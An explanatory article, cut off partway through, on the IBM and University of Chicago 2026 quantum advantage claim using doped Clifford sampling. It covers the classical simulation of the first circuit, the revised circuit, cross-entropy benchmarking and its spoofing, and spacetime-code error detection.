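# The IBM and University of Chicago Quantum Advantage Experiment of 2026

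## What was announced and what happened next

In July 2026, researchers from IBM and the University of Chicago announced a quantum advantage experiment, a computation they had run on an IBM quantum computer. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems that follow the laws of quantum mechanics. An ordinary ("classical") computer can simulate qubits, but this takes extra computation, sometimes an enormous amount. Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer does a computation that classical computers cannot practically do, and that there are grounds for trusting the result.

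The computation was a sampling task. The machine applies a fixed list of operations to several dozen qubits, reads out a string of 0s and 1s, and starts again. The strings come out at random, some more often than others, and the task is to produce them with the right probabilities. IBM and Chicago announced that their machine had done this for a list of operations that classical computers could not simulate, and that they had statistical evidence of its accuracy. Two weeks later another team computed the relevant probabilities classically. The IBM and Chicago researchers have since replaced the list with a harder one, so two different experiments have now appeared under the same title.

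### The order of events

The first circuit, or list of operations, was open to challenge before most people had heard of it. According to PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026), the challenge opened on 9 July 2026 on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website where research groups post candidate computations and other groups try to match them with classical computers. IBM and other organisations launched the tracker in November 2025.

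On 28 July Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) posted *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* on the preprint server arXiv. IBM and its partners held a news conference the same day, according to Live Science's *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (2026). In a press release on 30 July, IBM (2026) described a computation on 70 qubits that used 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates and took about 15 minutes. In the same release, Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, declared that the field was now in the "quantum advantage era".

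Alongside this paper, IBM presented two others written with the companies Qedma and Algorithmiq. Those papers are about simulating physical systems, and they use different circuits and kinds of evidence from this one. What happened to the sampling circuit in August did not affect them.

Press coverage in the following days took its figures from the announcement. TechSpot's *Researchers claim a major quantum computing breakthrough* (2026), published on 4 August, gives the same 70 qubits and 468 T gates. IBM wrote in *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, a blog post published with the press release, that "announcing quantum advantage does not close the case." Live Science noted that classical methods had overtaken most earlier claims of this sort.

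On 14 August Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) posted *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. They used 256 graphics processors to compute the exact probabilities of the 2,051 bitstrings that IBM had published from the first circuit. The probabilities were compatible with IBM's estimate of its own accuracy, and computing them disproved the claim that the circuit was beyond the reach of classical computers. They posted a second version of the paper on 30 October.

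The IBM and Chicago team responded by changing the circuit. In a note at the end of the third and current version of their paper, Martiel and colleagues explain that the simulation had exploited the shape of the first circuit, an open chain of qubits, and that they have now closed the chain into a ring. This version dates from after 14 August, since the note cites the simulation paper. At least one revision was probably out by 30 October, because the abstract that Manabe and colleagues posted that day refers to "the first version" of IBM's paper. Manabe, Gu and Pan also co-wrote the revised paper. Their involvement presumably makes its estimates of classical difficulty better informed, but it also means that the people who simulated the first circuit are no longer independent of the work on the second.

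| | First circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Posted 28 July 2026, announced 30 July | Posted after 14 August 2026 |
| Shape | Open chain | Closed ring |
| Qubits | 70 | 64 |
| Entangling layers | 70 | 73 |
| T gates | 468 | 314 |
| Simulated classically? | Yes, in August 2026 | No simulation reported |

The two circuits are easy to confuse. The press release and the University of Chicago's *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer* both describe the first circuit. The current paper describes the revised circuit under the same title and arXiv number, so a reader who follows a link from a July news story finds 64 qubits where the story has 70. Some figures don't distinguish the circuits. The first circuit's run took 16.1 minutes, according to PostQuantum, and the revised circuit's took 14.5, so "about 15 minutes"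 could describe either. The researchers also report a tenfold reduction in gate errors for both. Some accounts give totals of 97 qubits for the first circuit and 76 for the revised one, which include extra qubits used only to catch errors.

### From amplitudes to probabilities

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit's state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, which here means that they have a direction as well as a size. Nobody can read them directly. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the probability of each outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. The measurement erases any other information in the amplitudes. Several qubits together have one amplitude for every possible bitstring, so two qubits have four amplitudes, three have eight, and $n$ have $2^n$.

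A gate is an operation on one or two qubits that changes the amplitudes by a fixed rule. Gates that act on different qubits can run at the same time, as a layer. A circuit's depth is the number of layers that have to run one after another.

For example, if two qubits both start at 0, the string 00 has amplitude 1 and the other three strings have amplitude 0.

1. A Hadamard gate on the first qubit splits its 0 evenly between 0 and 1. The strings 00 and 10 now have amplitude $1/\sqrt{2}$ each.
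2. A controlled-NOT gate flips the second qubit wherever the first is 1, which turns 10 into 11. The amplitudes are $1/\sqrt{2}$ for 00 and $1/\sqrt{2}$ for 11.
3. A T gate on the first qubit multiplies the amplitude of every string that begins with 1 by $\omega = e^{i\pi/4}$. This turns the amplitude's direction by an eighth of a circle and leaves its size alone.
4. A Hadamard gate on each qubit spreads 00 and 11 over all four strings. The contribution from 00 is positive everywhere. The contribution from 11 is positive for 00 and 11 and negative for 01 and 10.

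After step 2, a measurement would give 00 half the time and 11 half the time. Each qubit's result is random on its own, but the two always match. The qubits are entangled, which means that the pair has a definite state but neither qubit has one of its own.

The T gate in step 3 doesn't immediately change any probabilities, because they depend only on the sizes of the amplitudes, which the gate leaves unchanged. It affects the probabilities in step 4, when separate amplitudes add together. The strings 00 and 11 each end with amplitude $(1+\omega)/2\sqrt{2}$, and 01 and 10 each end with $(1-\omega)/2\sqrt{2}$. Squaring the sizes of these amplitudes gives a probability of $(2+\sqrt{2})/8 \approx 0.427$ for each of 00 and 11, and $(2-\sqrt{2})/8 \approx 0.073$ for each of 01 and 10. Without the T gate, $\omega$ is replaced by 1, and the two contributions to 01 cancel completely, as do the two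 contributions to 10.

| Output | Probability without the T gate | Probability with the T gate |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.5 | 0.427 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.073 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.427 |

Sampling means running the circuit repeatedly and recording the output string each time. With four possible outputs, a few thousand runs would give a good estimate of the 0.427 figure.

The IBM circuits use the same ingredients in larger numbers. Two-qubit gates (controlled-Z gates, close relatives of the controlled-NOT) join neighbouring qubits in a brickwork pattern, with single-qubit gates in between. Each row of bricks is one entangling layer. On the open chain of 70 qubits, one layer joins 35 pairs, and the next, shifted by one qubit, joins 34 and leaves the two end qubits idle. Seventy layers therefore contain 35 × (35 + 34) = 2,415 two-qubit gates, the number in the press release. The ring of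 64 qubits has no ends, so each of its 73 layers contains 32 two-qubit gates, for a total of 2,336.

The state of seventy qubits has $2^{70}$ amplitudes, about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, which would fill more than nine billion terabytes at eight bytes each. But storing every amplitude is only the crudest way to simulate a circuit, so this figure doesn't prove that a classical computer couldn't do it. The largest array that Manabe and colleagues needed in the August computation had $2^{35}$ entries.

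The bitstrings have no direct use, since they do not give the energy of a molecule or the factors of a number. The experiment did not show how quantum computers could perform useful tasks such as computing chemical reactions, although Live Science wrote that about the three July experiments as a group. Researchers choose sampling because today's machines can run it and there is strong theoretical evidence that it is hard for classical computers. Most earlier sampling experiments ran circuits with randomly chosen gates, a method called random circuit sampling (RCS). IBM and Chicago used a more orderly variant, doped Clifford sampling (DCS).

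### Clifford circuits and T gates

Without the T gate, the two-qubit example is a Clifford circuit, one built from a restricted set of gates that includes the Hadamard, the controlled-NOT and the controlled-Z. Classical computers can simulate such circuits efficiently, however many qubits there are, because they do not have to track the amplitudes. For example, two facts completely describe the state after step 2, because it is the only two-qubit state whose bits always agree both when measured immediately and when measured after a Hadamard gate is applied to each qubit. Similarly, 64 facts of this kind describe a Clifford state of 64 qubits, and each further Clifford gate changes them by a simple rule.

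T gates make this bookkeeping harder because one T gate can turn one such fact into a combination of two, the next can turn those into four, and so on. *Quantum Chaos is Quantum* (Leone, Oliviero and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard result that a known algorithm can simulate a Clifford circuit with $k$ added non-Clifford gates using computation that grows modestly with the number of qubits but exponentially with $k$. Adding such gates is called "doping" the circuit, and with 314 or 468 of them, following every branch is infeasible.

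A circuit needs both a lot of entanglement and many T gates to be hard to simulate classically. Magni and Turkeshi point out that Clifford circuits, which contain no T gates, can prepare highly entangled states and still be easy to simulate. If a circuit produces little entanglement, a classical computer can treat its parts almost separately, however many T gates it has. The first circuit's 468 T gates turned out not to matter, because the computation required by the method that Manabe and colleagues used depends on the layout of the two-qubit gates, not on how many T gates sit between them.

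### Noise and fidelity

The description so far has assumed perfect gates. On real hardware, each operation sometimes goes slightly wrong, qubits drift while they wait, and the final readout sometimes records a 0 as a 1. Physicists call these errors noise. Martiel and colleagues assume an error rate of 0.18% per two-qubit gate when they model their machine, but the revised circuit has 2,336 of those gates. If errors strike independently, the chance that none of the gates fails is $0.9982^{2336}$, or about 1.5%, before counting idle time and readout. The experiment therefore needs its extra qubits to flag many of the faulty runs, which the researchers throw away.

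Fidelity measures how much damage remains, using a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the machine's state matches the ideal one. Formally, it is $F = \langle\psi|\rho|\psi\rangle$, where $\psi$ is the ideal state and $\rho$ describes what the machine prepares, including random errors. It equals the probability that the machine's state would pass a perfect test for being $\psi$.

Fidelity is a property of the state, and the output strings can hide a bad one. Suppose that an error after step 2 of the example flips the sign of the amplitude of 11. A measurement at that point still gives 00 and 11 half the time each, exactly as it should. The fidelity is nevertheless zero, and later gates would expose the fault. (Without the T gate, the last two Hadamards would now yield only 01 and 10, the outputs that ought never to occur.)

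The researchers reported a fidelity of at least 0.284 for the first circuit and at least 0.349 for the revised one, both with 95% confidence. Both figures are far above the fidelity of a machine that emitted pure noise on 70 qubits, which would be $2^{-70}$, or effectively zero. PostQuantum warns against reading 0.284 as a success rate, which would imply that 72% of the runs contained undetected errors.

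### The two halves of an advantage claim

Anyone who claims quantum advantage has to show that the task is hard for classical computers and that the quantum computer carried it out faithfully.

The Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Benchmarking quantum advantage* defines advantage relative to what "is known to be possible" classically, and treats each claim as a hypothesis that someone may falsify. Mathematical arguments can show that a type of task becomes intractable as it grows, given certain unproven assumptions. For a particular 70-qubit circuit, the evidence of hardness is that good classical methods have been estimated to be too slow. A method nobody had thought of can overturn that evidence, as happened in August.

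Faithfulness is hard to establish because the answer is hard to check. Abhinav Kandala, a research scientist at IBM, put the problem to Live Science as a question: "how do you know you had the right result?" Someone who claims to have factored a large number can be tested by multiplying the factors, but sampling has no such simple check. Tossing 70 coins would also produce a string of 70 bits, and nobody could tell such strings from the right ones by looking. Telling them apart requires the ideal probabilities, which no classical computer can supply if the task is as hard as claimed.

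Counting repeats does not help either. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate the two-qubit circuit's probabilities because there are only four possible strings. But the first circuit produced 2,051 usable strings out of $10^{21}$ possibilities, so hardly any string is likely to appear twice.

Hardness also depends on faithfulness, because a classical computer may be able to imitate the blurred output of a noisy enough circuit by ignoring most of its fine structure. A low-fidelity machine might therefore be performing an easier task than the one its designers specified. Martiel and colleagues hold that noise must fall as circuits grow, or the advantage will not last.

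Researchers have usually checked smaller or simpler circuits and assumed that the large one behaves the same way. IBM concedes in its blog post that errors may spread quite differently in the large one. In the new experiment, the researchers measured the fidelity of the same circuit without its T gates, which leaves a Clifford circuit, and then bounded how much the T gates could lower that fidelity. This reasoning was tested independently on the first circuit only because that circuit proved easier than the researchers had thought, which made the ideal probabilities available. The revised circuit, with all 314 T gates in place, has not had such a test.

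## Statistical scores: how earlier sampling experiments were checked

In random circuit sampling (RCS), the method behind most earlier sampling experiments, the experimenters choose a circuit's gates at random, publish the list, and use the same circuit for every run. Usually the two-qubit gates follow a regular pattern and only the single-qubit gates between them are random. In his review of these experiments, *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026), Dominik Hangleiter, a theorist at Berkeley and ETH Zürich, describes the task as designed to suit the quantum machine as well as possible while being as hard as possible for classical computers. A random circuit has no pattern for a simulator to exploit, but it also has none that would help the experimenters catch errors, which is one reason IBM and Chicago chose a more orderly circuit.

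The standard way of checking the output comes from *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (Boixo, Isakov and colleagues, 2016). The team, mostly from Google, argued that about fifty qubits without error correction could outperform a supercomputer at RCS. Since the output strings look random, the team proposed using a classical computer to calculate how likely the ideal circuit was to produce each string the machine had produced. A working machine should produce the likely strings more often than chance would. This method is called cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB).

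### The linear and logarithmic scores

If the machine outputs $M$ strings $x_1, \dots, x_M$, and the ideal circuit would produce string $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the linear score is

$$F = \frac{2^n}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(x_i) - 1.$$

The average probability of a string is $1/2^n$, so the score measures how far the observed strings exceed the average.

Suppose a two-qubit circuit should give 00 with probability 0.5, 01 and 10 with probability 0.25 each, and 11 never. A perfect sampler's strings have an average ideal probability of $0.5^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.375$, so it scores $4 \times 0.375 - 1 = 0.5$. Strings chosen by coin toss have an average of 0.25 and score 0. A machine that works perfectly in half its runs and outputs random strings in the other half scores 0.25, so dividing by the perfect sampler's 0.5 gives the share of perfect runs. But a machine that prints 00 every time scores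 1, twice the perfect sampler's score.

For large random circuits the division is unnecessary, because a perfect sampler scores about 1. Each string's amplitude is the sum of a huge number of contributions pointing in effectively random directions, and the resulting probabilities follow a known curve, the Porter-Thomas distribution. With $D = 2^n$ possible strings, the density of strings at probability $p$ is

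$$\Pr(p) = D e^{-Dp}.$$

About 63% of strings are less likely than average, and about 14% are more than twice as likely as average. Google's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) compares this pattern to the bright and dark speckles of laser light.

A perfect sampler lands on each string in proportion to its probability, so it favours the bright speckles. There are $D^2 e^{-Dp}\,dp$ strings with probability close to $p$, and the sampler hits one of them with probability $pD^2e^{-Dp}\,dp$. The average ideal probability of its strings is therefore

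$$\int_0^\infty p^2 D^2 e^{-Dp}\,dp = \frac{2}{D},$$

twice the average over all strings, and the score is $D \times 2/D - 1 = 1$.

This depends on the Porter-Thomas shape, which Clifford circuits don't have. A Clifford circuit gives equal probability to every string in some set and zero to the rest. For the Clifford circuits to which IBM and Chicago add T gates, that set contains all the strings, so a perfect machine scores 0, the same as coin tosses. Martiel and colleagues found that the Porter-Thomas shape appears once the number of T gates is comparable to the number of qubits, and they used XEB on a version of the revised circuit with 75 T gates.

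The logarithmic score, which is closer to what Boixo and colleagues first proposed, is

$$F_{\log} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln\!\big(2^n p(x_i)\big) + \gamma, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577.$$

For Porter-Thomas probabilities, the average logarithm is $-\gamma$ for coin tosses and $1-\gamma$ for a perfect sampler, so this score also runs from 0 to 1. It penalizes unlikely strings much more heavily than the linear score does. In the two-qubit example, a single 11 would make it minus infinity. Google's team calculated that the linear score has less statistical error when fidelity is below 0.32, and the logarithmic score has less above that. Google's fidelity was far below 0.32. IBM's first circuit had a fidelity near 0.32, and the team that simulated it reported the logarithmic score.

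The error in either score shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of strings. Google's 2019 score was 0.00224, and measuring it to within a tenth of its value takes roughly 20 million strings. The 2,051 strings that IBM published are enough to clearly distinguish a score around 0.3 from zero.

### What the score assumes about noise

XEB depends only on the output strings, so some assumption has to connect it to fidelity. Google's team wrote the machine's state as a mixture,

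$$\rho = F\,|\psi\rangle\langle\psi| + (1-F)\,\chi,$$

where $\psi$ is the ideal state and $\chi$ is whatever the errors produce. If the strings from $\chi$ have nothing to do with the ideal probabilities, the first part contributes $F \times 1$ to the score, the second contributes nothing, and the score equals the fidelity. This is reasonable for deep random circuits, because later gates spread an error over many qubits. In the team's simulations, a single bit flip or phase flip typically cut the score to around $1/\sqrt{D}$.

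*Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage* (Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2021) examines when the XEB score fails to track fidelity. An error just before the measurement has no time to spread, so it can greatly reduce the fidelity while barely affecting the measured strings. Two errors close together can also cancel. XEB tracks fidelity if errors are independent, evenly spread and rare enough that the number of qubits times the error rate is small. Gao and colleagues expected XEB to overestimate the fidelity of the early experiments by only a few percent, provided the errors were independent.

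Theorists later found that the score tracks fidelity only when the error rate is below a sharp threshold. Hangleiter, who worked on this theory, gives the condition as $\varepsilon < c^*/n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per qubit per layer, $n$ is the number of qubits, and $c^*$ depends on the circuit design. Below the threshold, score and fidelity both fall as $e^{-\varepsilon nd}$ with depth $d$. Above it, fidelity keeps falling at that rate but the score falls more slowly, so the score overestimates fidelity by a growing factor as the circuit gets deeper. Google's 2019 experiment was at the threshold, and its 2024 experiment was well below it.

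The score can also underestimate the fidelity. Hangleiter points out that for a typical random circuit there is a state with fidelity of about $\pi/4$, or 0.785, whose measured strings are perfectly uniform, so it would score 0. Nobody expects hardware to prepare that state by accident, but it shows that strings from one kind of measurement cannot determine the fidelity without some knowledge of the noise. Martiel and colleagues say their own method has an advantage here because it allows noise that is strong, uneven and correlated, though it also relies on assumptions.

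### Checking circuits that nobody can simulate

Both scores need the ideal probabilities $p(x_i)$, so they can be computed only for circuits that a classical computer can simulate. Google's team could score full circuits of up to 37 qubits on one large server, but needed a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany for some circuits of 43 qubits. The team could not score the 53-qubit circuits behind the 2019 claim. Villalonga, Boixo and colleagues (2019) write in *A flexible high-performance simulator for verifying and benchmarking quantum circuits* that past the classical limit "XEB can no longer be performed". They suggest extrapolating from circuits with fewer qubits, less depth or more Clifford gates.

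Google simplified its circuits in two ways:

- In a patch circuit, the team removed every two-qubit gate along a line dividing the chip. Each half was then small enough to score separately, and multiplying the two results gave an estimate for the whole.
- In an elided circuit, the team removed only some of the early gates along the line. The halves still became entangled, which made the test more realistic and the simulation more expensive.

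When the team could also score the full circuit, the patch circuits' fidelity was typically within about 5% of the full circuit's, and the elided circuits' fidelity averaged 1.01 times the full circuit's. The team also predicted the patch results to within 10–20% by multiplying together the separately measured success rates of all the gates and readouts. Quantinuum, whose qubits are trapped ions, instead ran a circuit forwards and then backwards and counted how often the qubits returned to their starting state.

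Hangleiter calls the resulting evidence "a proxy of a proxy of the quantum fidelity", but he accepts it. The estimates came from circuits that differed from the hard ones in size or structure, and they agreed. They could all be wrong only if something in the hardware changed just as the circuits became too hard to check. Other researchers have since computed the true score of the 2019 experiment, and it matched Google's estimate within the error bars. That is good evidence for the method, although the circuit was no longer hard by then, as later happened with IBM's first circuit.

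A circuit's output may also be too hard to check even when it is easy enough to imitate. A classical simulator needs only a rough approximation to match a low-fidelity machine, but computing the score requires accurate probabilities, however low the machine's fidelity.

### Getting a high score without the right state

An XEB score supports a claim of quantum advantage only if the score is also hard to reach classically. Aaronson and Gunn (2019) proved that it is in *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, assuming that no efficient algorithm can estimate the probability of a particular output string even slightly better than by always guessing $1/2^n$.

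In *Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking in Shallow Quantum Circuits*, Barak, Chou and Gao (2020) gave what they believed was the first algorithm designed to get a good score without simulating the whole circuit. In a shallow circuit, each output bit depends on only a few of the inputs. Their algorithm picks output bits that depend on separate groups of inputs, computes how biased each of those bits is, samples them accordingly, and sets the rest by coin toss. This showed that a good score doesn't require a full simulation. But the guaranteed score contains a factor of $15^{-d}$, which is around $3 \times 10^{-24}$ at depth 20, so the method did not threaten Google's experiment, as they acknowledged.

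Gao and colleagues came much closer to the scores of real experiments. Their algorithm deletes the gates that connect different regions of the chip and simulates each region on its own. This works because scores and fidelities combine differently. If two separate halves each have a score of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.1, the fidelity of the whole is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, but its score is $1.1 \times 1.1 - 1 = 0.21$. The algorithm can then raise its score further by outputting only the strings it calculates to be most likely, the same trick as printing 00 every time.

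The algorithm reached 8% of Google's 2019 score in about a second on one graphics processor. It also reached 12% and 2% of the scores from two experiments at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). But if engineers add qubits without reducing the error rate, the quantum computer's score falls, while the algorithm's generally rises. Gao and colleagues also say that their results appear to refute a version of Aaronson and Gunn's assumption, at least for some circuits.

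If the achievement is the score, then an algorithm that gets the same score with little computation has achieved the same thing. This doesn't suggest that Google faked its data. Hangleiter estimates that the logarithm of the score falls by 0.4 to 0.5 with each circuit layer for the best spoofing algorithms, and by 0.2 to 0.4 for the Google and USTC machines. The machines are ahead for now, but nobody has shown that spoofing can't improve. He prefers to define the task as preparing a quantum state with a certain fidelity, which rules out these shortcuts. However, that definition requires trusting that the machine prepared a quantum state at all, and that its noise behaves as the physicists' tests indicate.

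### Sycamore and its successors

In 2019, Google made the first claim of quantum advantage based on RCS, using a 53-qubit chip called Sycamore. According to the review *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020), the circuit had 20 layers and 430 two-qubit gates. Each IBM circuit had more than five times as many two-qubit gates. Sampling took 200 seconds, and Google estimated that the Summit supercomputer would need 10,000 years. The size of the speed-up was disputed early on. Another review, *Superconducting Qubits* (2019), puts it at three to nine orders of magnitude, depending on the classical algorithm and hardware.

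Classical methods then improved enough to match Sycamore. Most of them used tensor network contraction, which writes the circuit as linked arrays of numbers and multiplies them together in a carefully chosen order. Sycamore's low fidelity made this much easier, because the calculation breaks into many separate terms, and summing only a fraction $f$ of them gives a state with fidelity of about $f$. A classical computer therefore needs only about 0.2% of the terms to match a machine with a fidelity of 0.2%.

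Hangleiter credits Pan, Chen and Zhang (2022) with producing samples that matched Google's score. At about the same time, Kalachev, Panteleev and colleagues produced a million samples at 0.2% fidelity in about 14.5 days on 32 graphics processors (*Classical Sampling of Random Quantum Circuits with Bounded Fidelity*, 2022). They could also spoof the score in four hours on a single graphics processor by picking the most likely strings from a large batch and adding random ones. Another group used 1,432 graphics processors in work published in 2025, and Hangleiter writes that matching the samples now takes minutes. Google's claim that the task was infeasible for classical computers has not held up, although its accuracy estimate has.

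By then the experiments had moved on. This is how they stood in December 2026, by Hangleiter's account:

| Experiment | Qubits | Classical simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 53 | Done |
| USTC, 2021 | 56 | Within reach, not done |
| Google, 2024 | Up to 70 | Not done |
| USTC, 2025 | 83 | Not done |
| Quantinuum, 2025 | 56 | Not done |
| Quantinuum, 2026 | 98 | Not done |

For the 56-qubit USTC circuit, Kalachev and colleagues estimated that a supercomputer with 4,480 graphics processors could produce a million samples in about four days. The later circuits are much harder to simulate. On the Google and USTC chips, the error rate of two-qubit gates fell from about 0.6% to 0.4%, which allowed larger circuits but left the fidelity at roughly 0.1%. Quantinuum's trapped-ion experiment has error rates of 0.15% or better and a fidelity of around 10%. Any ion can interact with any other,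 which makes the circuit harder to cut into pieces.

Higher fidelity also means that a classical computer must do more work to imitate the machine. If the work falls in proportion to fidelity, as it does in the best simulations of random circuits, imitating a machine with 0.1% fidelity takes a thousandth of the full calculation, while imitating IBM's revised circuit, with its certified fidelity of 0.349, would take about a third.

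Hangleiter concludes that the RCS experiments have achieved quantum advantage. When he informally polled people in the field, fewer than half agreed, and he thinks many of them had stopped following the subject after the Sycamore simulation. He compares the situation to the 1980s tests of Bell's inequalities, which convinced most physicists that entanglement was real although the experiments still had loopholes. The comparison seems fair for the hardness of the newer circuits, which capable people have tried for years to simulate without success. It seems weaker for the accuracy of the experiments, because nobody has computed the true score of any of the largest circuits. New experiments still rely on patches and mirrored circuits, including a September 2026 run on an IBM chip reported in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*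 (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Hangleiter considers verification the biggest weakness of the RCS experiments.

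## How the circuit is built to detect its own errors

XEB scores a large batch of strings, but it cannot separate the good runs from the bad ones. Doped Clifford sampling can partly do this, because Clifford circuits follow rules that experimenters can test during each run. The IBM and Chicago team first designed a Clifford circuit, then attached extra qubits that signal certain errors. They inserted the T gates last, only where the gates would not cause false error signals.

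### The underlying Clifford circuit

In the revised circuit, all 64 qubits start at 0 and a Hadamard gate acts on each. Layers of controlled-Z (CZ) gates follow in a brickwork pattern around the ring. A CZ gate flips the sign of the amplitude when both of its qubits are 1. After each CZ layer, every qubit goes through a $\sqrt{X}$ gate, which is half of a bit flip. About half of these $\sqrt{X}$ gates, chosen at random, have an S gate just before them. An S gate equals two T gates in a row but, unlike a single T gate, belongs to the Clifford set. A final layer of single-qubit Clifford gates puts the state into a standard form.

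Martiel and colleagues chose a depth of 73 layers of CZ gates to create close to the maximum entanglement. They expected this to be enough because 64 layers can prepare any state that a Clifford circuit can produce on a ring of 64 qubits.

### A check on a single gate

Physicists describe errors with three Pauli operators. X swaps the amplitudes of 0 and 1, Z flips the sign of the amplitude of 1, and Y does both. Experimenters can also apply these operators on purpose. A Pauli operator before a Clifford gate always has the same effect as one or more Pauli operators after it. For example, applying Z before a Hadamard gate has the same effect as applying X after it. Applying Z, then the Hadamard, then X gives the same result as the Hadamard alone, because the X cancels the effect of the Z.

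An extra qubit, called an ancilla, can use this fact to test whether something went wrong around the Hadamard gate:

1. The ancilla starts with amplitude $1/\sqrt{2}$ for both 0 and 1.
2. A controlled-Z gate applies Z to the data qubit if the ancilla is 1.
3. The Hadamard gate acts on the data qubit, as it would have done anyway.
4. A controlled-X gate (another name for the controlled-NOT) applies X to the data qubit if the ancilla is 1.
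5. A Hadamard gate acts on the ancilla, and the machine measures it.

If the data qubit ends in the same state whether the ancilla is 0 or 1, the ancilla is undisturbed and step 5 always gives 0. If the two states differ only by an overall minus sign, the sign passes to the ancilla. The ancilla's amplitudes are then $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, and step 5 always gives 1.

Suppose the data qubit starts with amplitudes $(a, b)$ for 0 and 1. If there is no error and the ancilla is at 0, the Hadamard gate produces $(a+b,\ a-b)$, ignoring a factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$. If the ancilla is at 1, the Z gives $(a, -b)$, the Hadamard gives $(a-b,\ a+b)$, and the X swaps these to $(a+b,\ a-b)$, the same result as with the ancilla at 0. The table shows this case and three others, with $\omega = e^{i\pi/4}$.

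| Between steps 2 and 3 | Data qubit if ancilla is 0 | Data qubit if ancilla is 1 | Ancilla result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(a+b,\ a-b)$ | $(a+b,\ a-b)$ | 0 |
| X error | $(a+b,\ b-a)$ | $(-a-b,\ a-b)$ | 1 |
| Z error | $(a-b,\ a+b)$ | $(a-b,\ a+b)$ | 0 |
| T gate | $(a+\omega b,\ a-\omega b)$ | $(a+\omega b,\ a-\omega b)$ | 0 |

An X error on the data qubit flips the ancilla. A Z error reverses the sign of the data qubit's amplitude of 1, but the ancilla still gives 0, so the error goes undetected. A T gate also changes only the amplitude of 1. Both operations have the same effect whether they come before or after the controlled-Z gate, so an experimenter can apply a T gate on either side of it without triggering the check.

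Between steps 3 and 4, after the Hadamard gate, a Z error flips the ancilla and an X error goes unnoticed, the reverse of what happens before the gate. A T gate there would make the ancilla read 1 with probability $(1-\cos 45^\circ)/2$, or about 15%, even on an error-free machine.

A check like this is worthwhile only if it covers many gates at once. On the chip that ran the revised circuit, the CZ gates attached to the ancillas have an average error rate of about 0.15%, against 0.02% for a typical single-qubit gate, so checking one gate would introduce more errors than it caught. The ancilla can also pass its own errors to the data qubit. If the ancilla's bit flips between steps 2 and 4, it still gives 0 at the end, but the data qubit acquires an X error. Errors that spread from an ancilla in this way are called hook errors.

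### Checks that cover a whole circuit

The mathematical framework comes from *Spacetime codes of Clifford circuits* (2023), by Delfosse and Paetznick at Microsoft. It uses redundancy among a circuit's measurements to detect errors. For example, if a circuit measures the same property twice in a row, the two results should agree, and a disagreement reveals an error. Delfosse and Paetznick proved that linear equations describe all such relations in a Clifford circuit, and gave an algorithm for finding them.

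They then imagined a code with a separate qubit for every qubit of the circuit at every time step. An error at a particular place and moment in the circuit becomes an error on one qubit of this imaginary code, so existing techniques for error-correcting codes apply to it. Delfosse and Paetznick called this a spacetime code, a term they took from the physicist Daniel Gottesman. The idea goes back to Bacon, Flammia, Harrow and Shi, who turned a more restricted class of circuits into codes. *Fault-tolerant transformations of spacetime codes* (2025) broadens the definition to cover measurements that would become redundant if the circuit had more measurements later on.

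IBM's circuits measure the data qubits only once, at the end, which leaves no earlier results to compare, so the team had to add checks. In *Low-overhead error detection with spacetime codes*, Martiel and Javadi-Abhari (2025) had shown how to add checks to any Clifford circuit without many extra qubits or gates. Both work at IBM and co-authored the 2026 paper.

A check on a whole circuit works like the one-gate example, but with more Pauli operators. The designer looks for a set of them that can go into the circuit at different places without changing what it does. To test a set, the designer moves each operator $P_i$ back to the start of the circuit, changing it at each gate as the rules require. If $B(P_i)$ is the equivalent operator at the start, the set is valid when

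$$\prod_i B(P_i) = I,$$

where $I$ means doing nothing. In the one-gate example, the X after the Hadamard becomes a Z when it moves back through the gate, and this cancels the Z that was already there. The condition is slightly looser for IBM's circuits. All their qubits start at 0, where a Z has no effect, so leftover Z operators do not matter.

The CZ gates allow a check on one qubit to detect errors on others. A Z operator passes through a CZ gate unchanged, but an X operator picks up a Z on the neighbouring qubit. An operator can spread around the ring as it moves back through many layers.

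Each check needs one ancilla, which must be next to the qubits it acts on, and one two-qubit gate for every Pauli operator in the check's set. An earlier method, coherent Pauli checks, uses operators on many qubits at the same moment. According to IBM's tutorial *Low-overhead error detection with spacetime codes*, named after the 2025 paper, this method requires so many qubit swaps on IBM's chips that the circuit often becomes too deep to run. Spacetime checks can instead use operators on a single qubit at many different moments. In the revised circuit, every ancilla is coupled to just one data qubit. The 12 ancillas use 308 two-qubit gates in total, an average of about 26 each.

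A computer can easily solve the equations for valid checks, but finding solutions with few operators is hard. The team used a search that does not guarantee the best answer:

1. For a given data qubit, the program picks two places between its gates at random and tries all nine pairs of Pauli operators there.
2. It adds further operators on the same qubit, trying to make the whole set cancel.
3. It repeats this 1,000 times, which produces up to 9,000 valid checks.
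4. It scores them with a model of the chip's noise and keeps the one that leaves the least noise undetected, ignoring errors that earlier checks already detect.

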